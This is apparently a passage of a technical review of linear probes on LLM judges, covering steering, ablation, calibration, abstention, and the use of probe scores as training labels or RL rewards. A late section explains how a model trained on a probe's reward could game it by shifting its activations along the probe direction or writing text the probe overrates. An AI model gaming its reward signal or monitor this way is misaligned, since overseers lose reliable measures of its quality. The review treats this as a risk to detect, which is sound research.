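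Steering along the axis shifted Qwen's choices between positive and negative words, but had no significant effect on its choices between neutral words, such as "apple" and "banana".

Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis makes the model justify a stance it has already taken. However, their formula adds the axis at every token, so it steers both the reasoning and the answer. Steering may simply make the model accept the claim that "i" comes before "h", and the wrong answer would then follow from that reasoning. In some cases correct reasoning precedes a wrong answer, which suggests that steering can also act on the answer directly. Steering only the reasoning in some runs and only the answer in others would help to separate these effects.

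The quality of the arguments also depended on the direction of the push. When the model evaluated controversial statements, 66.7% of its arguments were still sound at the strongest push towards opposition, but only 36.7% at the strongest push towards support. The statements included conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, such as "Aliens have visited Earth", which are easier to oppose than to support with sound arguments.

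### Steering towards the truth

Truth directions have much smaller effects. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the log probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

Directions specific to one kind of truth increased the difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. If the correct answer started out ten times as probable as the wrong one, a specific direction would make it about 10.5 times as probable, and the general direction about 9.3 times. The effects were smallest when the model initially gave the wrong answer a higher probability, so steering mostly changed its confidence in answers it already had right.

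The test favoured directions for factual truth, because all the questions were factual. The general direction also had to work on sycophantic lies, and the direction specific to sycophancy reduced the difference more than the general one did. A test on sycophantic answers might therefore rank the directions differently. But the result shows that a direction can detect many kinds of falsehood and still be a poor way to make a model more truthful.

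### Removing a direction

Maiya and colleagues prompted five Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models to judge pairs from MT-Bench and removed their probe directions at every layer, but only from the activation at the last token of the prompt. The models' F1 scores changed by at most 0.03, and the largest change was an improvement. Maiya and colleagues take this as evidence that the models don't use these directions when they judge.

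The preference direction that steered Gemma effectively gave a similar result. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from every token, the model made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs, even at layer 23, where steering worked best. When they removed a random direction instead, the model made the same choice in only 75% to 96% of pairs.

Surprisingly, removing a random direction did more damage. Gilg and colleagues suggest that it may disrupt directions the model does use. It may also remove more of the activation. A few directions in the residual stream often have very large values, and a random direction will usually overlap with them slightly. A probe's direction is less likely to overlap with them if those values don't help predict preferences. Measuring how much each removal shortens the activations would test this second explanation.

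Cho and colleagues also found that plain ablation, which removes the moral direction once, didn't reliably affect moral ratings, so they subtracted the component twice, which reverses it. In Qwen2.5 7B, this reduced the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, didn't change, so the reversal hadn't damaged the model's ratings in general.

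Reversing the moral direction also made the model's other ratings more accurate. The correlation between its price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, and its grammar ratings moved closer to people's. Cho and colleagues found similar improvements in two other models and conclude that moral information normally interferes with these judgements.

At first, it is puzzling that reversal helped, because it should reverse the interference instead of removing it. Suppose a model's price rating equals the price plus twice the moral value, where the two are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount. We can compare two cases:

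| Correlation of rating with price | Before | Removed once | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All moral influence passes through the direction | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Half passes through it and half elsewhere | 0.45 | 0.71 | 1 |

If all of moral value's influence on the price ratings passes through the direction, reversing it turns "plus twice the moral value" into "minus twice the moral value", so moral value still affects the ratings just as strongly. If only half of the influence passes through the direction, the reversed half cancels the other half. Cho and colleagues say they aren't certain why plain removal worked less well, but mention that the model could represent morality redundantly. Their results fit that explanation. If it is right, the model's price ratings after the reversal should be much less correlated with moral value, either positively or negatively.

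Removing a bias may also fail to make a judge more accurate. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the direction for length from their judges, the measured length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, but the judges' agreement with human labels didn't change. This fits their finding that verdicts were no better than chance even on pairs where length didn't favour the wrong answer. A few attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, caused part of the position bias. Switching off the most important ones reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads.

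### Where the verdict takes shape

The best layer for reading a judgement may not be the best one for changing it. Mukherjee and Sitaram patched activations in 41 judges and recorded the earliest layer at which this reliably flipped the verdict. The median was 58% of the way through the model (roughly layer 23 in a 40-layer model), while the logit lens matched the final verdict only from about 91% (roughly layer 36).

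The middle layers therefore seem to hold information that later layers can use but the lens can't yet read. The order was the same in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. The depths are approximate, because the researchers tested ten depths with a few items per judge. They apply to comparisons between two answers; when judges scored a single answer, patching flipped the result only in the last tenth of the model.

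The depth at which a patch flips a model's verdict doesn't predict how much a probe improves on that verdict. This makes sense because the patch changes the model's own decision, while the probe picks out information that matches human labels. A model could reach the wrong verdict in an early layer and still represent which answer people would prefer.

Researchers sometimes skip interventions and measure how much each component adds directly to the verdict's score. Mukherjee and Sitaram found this a poor substitute for switching components off. The two methods' rankings of components had a correlation of only 0.31. Direct contributions peaked at layer 30, but switching components off had its largest effect at layer 18. About 82% of the biased effect was indirect, passing through other components before reaching the output.

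Gilg and colleagues followed a choice through Gemma's layers. Steering the tasks' tokens worked mainly between layers 17 and 26 and best at layer 23, whereas the probe transferred best at layer 32. They then ran the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied the activation at the end-of-turn token into the original run. Copying it at any one layer from 28 to 34 flipped more than half the choices, but copying it at any one layer up to 24 or from 35 onward had almost no effect.

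This suggests the model evaluates the tasks at their own tokens, collects the result at the end-of-turn token, and passes it on. After layer 35, the probe could still read the preference at that token, but changing the activation there no longer affected the choice. A researcher who tested only late layers might wrongly conclude that the model never used the information.

The activation at the end-of-turn token seems to partly indicate which position to choose. In a smaller test, copying it into another prompt at all layers flipped about 84% of choices. It still flipped about 31% when the researchers replaced both tasks in the receiving prompt with unrelated ones, so the rest of the effect depended on the tasks.

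### Explaining a null result

Redundancy is probably the best explanation for why removing the preference direction from Gemma had so little effect. At layer 32, Gilg and colleagues found directions perpendicular to the original that predicted preferences on familiar kinds of task almost as well, so the model may be able to use those instead. The choice of layer is unlikely to be the reason, since removal also failed at the layer where steering worked best.

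However, only the original direction worked well on new topics. So the model does not necessarily need the direction that transfers best. When it chooses between two coding tasks, for example, it may be able to rely on directions that work only for coding.

Gilg and colleagues note that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change. Removing ten or twenty preference directions together would test this, provided the researcher also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

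The null result from Maiya and colleagues is harder to explain. They point out that many different directions could classify the answers well, in which case removing one would leave the others. Another possibility is that the direction they removed had little to do with how most layers represented the judgement. Their formula uses a single direction, p, and their main probes read the last layer, so they may have removed the last layer's direction from every layer. Gilg and colleagues found that probe directions from early and late layers of Gemma-3-27B were close to perpendicular.

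Maiya and colleagues suggest that the probes may also detect whether the model agrees with the verdict already written in the prompt. The probe direction would then reflect the model's judgement without influencing its output.

At the last layer, we can calculate when this happens. After the final normalisation, the margin between "1" and "2" is r·x, where r is the difference between the output weights for the two words. Removing p changes the margin to

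r·x − (x·p / p·p)(r·p).

If p is perpendicular to r, the last term is zero and the verdict can't change, even if p predicts human preferences perfectly. No such simple formula exists for earlier layers, because p can affect the verdict through the computation in later layers.

To distinguish these explanations in a model that judges summaries, a researcher could fit a coherence probe at each layer, using activations from just before the verdict. They could then steer and ablate with each layer's own direction and measure the change in the margin. If steering worked but ablation didn't, redundancy would be the likely reason, and ablating several directions together should eventually change the margin. If neither worked at any layer or token, the probe would more likely be reading a by-product of the judgement.

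## Using the probe's scores

A probe can be a good grader even if its direction has no effect on the judge model's verdicts. A developer can use the probe's scores to replace the verdicts, to decide which verdicts a person should check, or to train another model. But the developer could also use the probe's training labels to choose a better prompt or fine-tune the judge.

### A probe, a better prompt or fine-tuning

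A better prompt is the easiest of these to try. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared several methods on six judges and four benchmarks, with a budget of 256 human labels. The judges' stated verdicts averaged 0.568 accuracy. Taking the majority of five sampled verdicts raised this to 0.581, averaging over both answer orders to 0.600, and telling the judge to ignore length and position to 0.617. A logit-lens probe reached 0.682, so the instruction alone achieved about two fifths of the probe's gain. The probe's lead came from LLMBar and RewardBench 2, where length predicts the labels. On JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena, the probe did slightly worse than the other fixes.

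The accuracy of prompting depends heavily on the size of the judge model. When Galatolo and Beloucif ran an automatic prompt optimiser on Qwen 3 0.6B, its accuracy stayed at chance on three preference datasets. Qwen 3 14B, prompted without any labels, picked the preferred answer in 89.9% of pairs from Nectar, while a probe on the 0.6B model with 500 labels reached 75.3%. However, GPT-4 ranked the answers in Nectar, and another language model may rank answers by similar criteria. On HH-RLHF, where people chose the preferred answers, none of the five prompted judges they tested scored above 51.2%.

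The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. Maiya and colleagues used the same 5,000 examples for probes and fine-tuned judges, on Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. At every size, the probes outperformed both full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. On text quality, even the unsupervised probes outperformed the fine-tuned judges.

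The table gives accuracies from other comparisons. The first two rows come from Mukherjee and Sitaram and the rest from Galatolo and Beloucif.

| Judge and method | Labels | Prompted judge | Probe | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 24B judge, full fine-tuning | 3,349 | 0.700 | 0.753 | 0.659 |
| Four judges, LoRA | 256 | 0.550 | 0.634 | 0.724 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, LoRA, HH-RLHF | 500 | 0.496 | 0.577 | 0.565 |
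| Qwen 3 0.6B, LoRA, Nectar | 500 | 0.498 | 0.753 | 0.855 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, LoRA, UltraFeedback | 500 | 0.502 | 0.621 | 0.572 |

Fine-tuning did better than probes with 256 labels and worse with 3,349 and 5,000. Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to overtake probes as labels increase, because it adjusts far more parameters. That may be true for any one task, but it can't explain these results.

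The fine-tuning recipe probably explains more. Mukherjee and Sitaram ran the full fine-tune with untuned default settings, and say a different recipe might have done better. Fine-tuning mostly taught the judge to reply in the right format. The share of replies their software could read rose from 0.3% to 100%, but accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, fell from 0.716 to 0.569. On the other benchmarks, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 0.690 to 0.715, still below the probe's 0.781.

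The LoRA comparison used the 41-parameter logit-lens probe, which is usually less accurate than a probe on the residual stream. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the logit-lens probe scored 0.592, the judge's own verdicts 0.667, and LoRA 0.753. A stronger probe might have narrowed the gap with LoRA.

Combining fine-tuning with probing doesn't seem to help much. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models decide whether an answer met a single criterion, with labels from GPT-4o. Across four model sizes and two datasets, probes on the fine-tuned judges did worse than probes on the original models in six of eight cases. The fine-tuned judges' own verdicts beat probes on the original models in one of the eight.

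With a few hundred labels, both a probe and LoRA are worth testing on held-out items. A probe leaves the judge unchanged, so it can't cause the kind of damage that the full fine-tune did on safety. The logit-lens probe for the 24B judge also takes up only 164 bytes, compared with 94 GB for the fine-tuned model.

### Estimating confidence

A probe can also estimate how likely a verdict is to be right. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had LLM judges reason about two answers, express their uncertainty and give a verdict. They then fitted a linear probe to the activation at the last token, using a label of 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. The probe therefore predicts whether the judge is right instead of choosing an answer itself.

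They trained the probe with the Brier loss, the average squared difference between the predicted probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ:

(1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time. If it assigns 95% confidence to every answer, its loss is 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.2725. If it always assigns 70%, its loss is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, the lowest possible with constant confidence. To do better, it has to assign higher confidence to easy items than to hard ones. If it is right on 90% of one half of the items and 50% of the other half, and assigns 90% confidence to the first half and 50% to the second, the loss falls to 0.17.

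Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that verdicts with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The expected calibration error measures the mismatch. Verdicts are grouped by confidence, and the error is the average gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. A judge that is right 70% of the time has an error of 0.25 if its confidence is always 95%, and zero if its confidence is always 70%.

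The table compares the judges' stated confidence with the probes' estimates on two benchmarks that the researchers didn't use for training. Lower values are better, and "J1" marks models fine-tuned as judges.

| Judge | JudgeBench, stated | JudgeBench, probe | RewardBench, stated | RewardBench, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.188 | 0.119 | 0.038 | 0.145 |
| Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.045 | 0.067 |
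| Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.059 | 0.027 | 0.106 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.263 | 0.135 | 0.007 | 0.190 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.155 | 0.074 | 0.078 | 0.140 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.113 | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.128 |

The probes did better for all six judges on JudgeBench and worse for all six on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probes being conservative. RewardBench is easier, so a judge that always reports high confidence is usually right and appears well calibrated. For example, a judge that always reported 95% confidence would have no calibration error on a benchmark where it was right 95% of the time, even though its confidence still wouldn't distinguish its right judgements from its wrong ones.

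They add that caution is useful where confident mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine or law. That is reasonable, but a probe that gives 80% confidence to verdicts that are right 95% of the time is still miscalibrated, and will lead people to check many cases unnecessarily. A developer can correct this with some labelled items from the new setting, by fitting a rising curve that maps the probe's confidence to the observed accuracy.

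A well-calibrated probe can also still fail to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. On JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC for telling them apart was 0.71 for Qwen 32B but 0.52 for Llama 8B, barely better than guessing. The Llama 8B probe had a lower calibration error than the judge's stated confidence, yet it would be almost no help in choosing which verdicts to check.

The probe's scores, like its verdicts, should be compared with the model's output probabilities. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) tested how well the probability of a model's chosen answer identified its mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Adding information from the activations raised the AUROC from 0.650 to 0.829 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.809 to 0.811 for Llama 3.1 8B.

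### Leaving the hard cases to people

A system can abstain when its confidence is low and pass the item to a person. In the earlier example, a judge that answered only the half of the items it was 90% sure of would raise its accuracy from 70% to 90%. A judge that was 70% sure of every item would gain nothing by abstaining, even though it is perfectly calibrated.

Mukherjee and Sitaram compared abstaining based on the probe's confidence with abstaining based on the margin of the judge's verdict. Their measure in effect averages accuracy over every possible share of items answered, from the most confident few to all of them. The table shows this measure and each method's accuracy without abstention, using order-averaged verdicts for the judge.

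| Benchmark | Probe, all items | Probe, with abstention | Verdict, all items | Verdict, with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.758 | 0.822 | 0.456 | 0.431 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.840 | 0.921 | 0.684 | 0.744 |
| MT-Bench | 0.739 | 0.823 | 0.697 | 0.780 |
| JudgeBench | 0.540 | 0.555 | 0.545 | 0.567 |

On LLMBar, the probe leads the judges by 0.391 with abstention and by 0.302 without it, so most of its advantage comes from choosing better answers rather than from abstention. The judges' margins were misleading on this benchmark because their more confident verdicts were wrong more often. On MT-Bench, abstention improved both methods' results by about 0.08, so the judges' margins were as good as the probe's scores for deciding which items to skip.

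Another policy decides cases automatically only if it can keep accuracy at 90% or higher. It decided every case on RewardBench 2, 88% on the easy RewardBench set and none on the hardest subjective benchmarks. Length alone predicts nearly all the labels on RewardBench 2, so the result there is less impressive than it sounds.

### Training another model on the probe's labels

Preference training requires many pairs of answers, each with the better one labelled. Mukherjee and Sitaram labelled the same pairs in three ways, using a judge's verdicts, a probe on that judge and the original human labels. They trained small models on each set with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The table shows the models' accuracy on held-out human preferences.

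| Pairs and judge | Trained model | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.463 | 0.787 | 0.825 |
| LLMBar, Qwen2.5 7B | 3B | 0.625 | 0.775 | 0.863 |
| RewardBench 2, Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.906 | 0.931 | 0.960 |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2 9B | 1.5B | 0.940 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| RewardBench 2, Qwen2.5 7B | 3B | 0.923 | 0.934 | 0.963 |

In the first row, probe labels closed about 90% of the gap between verdict labels and human labels. The test had only 80 items, so the difference between probe labels (0.787) and human labels (0.825) could easily be chance, but the difference between probe labels and verdict labels (0.463) could not. In the last row, a repeat of the experiment found no advantage for the probe.

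The large gain on LLMBar may again come largely from length, since always choosing the shorter answer scores 0.80, about as well as training on probe or human labels. Training a fourth model on labels that always favour the shorter answer would show how much of the gain came from length.

Galatolo and Beloucif also tested whether labelling a larger collection with a probe beats training directly on the human labels. They started with 500 human-labelled pairs from HH-RLHF. An LLM judge then compared models trained with DPO on 50,000 probe-labelled pairs against models trained on the original 500. The models trained on probe labels won more often than they lost for four of five base models. The clearest win was for Qwen 3 14B (47.0% to 28.6%; the rest were ties), and the exception was Qwen 3 0.6B.

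Galatolo and Beloucif then gave the directly trained models more human labels. The probe-labelled models still did better in four of five cases against models trained on 1,000 labels, but did worse in all five against models trained on 2,500. Using 500 labels through a probe was therefore roughly as effective as using between 1,000 and 2,500 labels directly, at least for this dataset and training method.

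They report that another training method, IPO, tolerates the probe's mistakes better than DPO. With IPO, some probe-labelled models even beat models trained on all 50,000 original labels. But on Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO models trained on random labels beat the probe-labelled ones for all five base models. IPO training itself may therefore be harming the models, and beating the original labels is weak evidence that the probe's labels are good. The DPO results are more convincing, because probe labels beat random ones in 13 of 15 comparisons.

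### Using the probe as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the probe scores each new answer as the model produces it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes this way to reduce hallucinations. The method is attractive because running a probe takes much less compute than running a judge that writes out its reasoning.

Xie and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer science questions, using rewards from a probe on a frozen Qwen3-1.7B. The trained model's score on the grading criteria, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 0.232 to 0.643. When the rewards came instead from the stated verdicts of an 8-billion-parameter judge, the score rose to 0.594 and judging took 10.7 times as long.

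However, more accurate probes did not produce better models. For each probe design, the table shows agreement with GPT-4o on a fixed set of answers (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met") and the result of training a model on rewards from a probe of that design.

| Model the probe reads | Agreement on fixed answers | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
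| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The 8B probe agreed most closely with GPT-4o but produced the worst model. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes scored too many answers close to the maximum. Their training method compares several answers to the same question, so the model learns little if all of them score 0.99. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses a probe to reward a model for writing useful training tasks, also found that accuracy and calibration on held-out examples weren't enough to predict successful training.

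In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4o supplied both the probe's labels and the final scores, so a model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o's mistakes would also have scored well. Two other checks make it less likely that this fully explains the trained model's scores. Members of the research team compared 100 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them, and preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained one's in 72. Accuracy on a separate set of science questions with fixed answers rose from 0.335 to 0.388. Neither check compared the probe-trained model with the one trained on the 8B judge's verdicts, so the evidence that the probe gave the better reward still depends on GPT-4o.

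### Why training calls for fresh validation

Validation on a fixed model measures how accurate the probe is on that model's answers. Training on the probe's scores then favours high-scoring answers, including those with mistakenly high scores.

Suppose a probe's score is an answer's quality plus an independent error, each with a standard deviation of 1. If we pick the highest-scoring of 100 answers, its score will be about 3.5 on average, of which only about 1.8 is quality and the rest is error. Yet the same probe would look respectable in an ordinary test, with a correlation of 0.71 between score and quality. Training can select for high scores much more strongly than this, and it can reinforce kinds of error that were rare in the validation data, such as a phrase that raises the score without improving the answer.

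If the probe reads the activations of the model being trained, the model can also raise its score by shifting its activations along the probe direction, without writing anything better. Reading the activations of a separate frozen model prevents this, which is why *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* does it. The trained model can still learn to write text that the frozen model's probe overrates.

Probes often still work after ordinary retraining. Tsatsos (*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, 2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to chat and reasoning models built from the same bases. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the probes' AUROC fell by at most 0.015 and sometimes rose. But nobody had trained these models to change the probe's score, so the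 result is little evidence about models that have been rewarded for doing so. Tsatsos also looked at models trained with reinforcement learning, but their activations had barely changed from those of the base models, so it remains untested whether a probe still works after a large change.

After training a model on a probe's scores, a developer should collect new answers from the model, have people rate them without seeing the scores, and measure the probe's accuracy again. If the average score has risen much more than the human ratings, the model has probably learned to exploit the probe. Repeating the check during training would catch this earlier. The developer can also use the new ratings to refit the probe, as long as some are held out for testing.

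### What to report about a probe

Readers can judge a probe's results only if they know how the researchers got them. A report should include:

- who or what supplied the labels, how often the raters agreed, and what happened to ties;
- the exact model version, prompt, token, layer and fitting method, with the number of alternatives tried and the data used to choose between them;
- the number of labels for training, validation and testing, and how the split kept related items together;
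- the accuracy of the model's own output on the same test items, including its probabilities fitted to the same labels, and the settings of any fine-tuned judge in the comparison;
- the accuracy of a classifier that sees only length, and of the probe after shuffling the labels;
- results on each unfamiliar dataset separately, with the sign and threshold fixed in advance;
- both calibration and AUROC, if the scores serve as confidence estimates, along with the share of items left to people;
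- human ratings of answers written after training, if a model trained on the scores, and whether the probe read a frozen model;
- which claims the evidence supports, and which it doesn't. Mukherjee and Sitaram set a good example with a table that matches each claim to its evidence and lists the claims they don't make, such as that the judge used the probe's direction or that probes beat fine-tuning in general.
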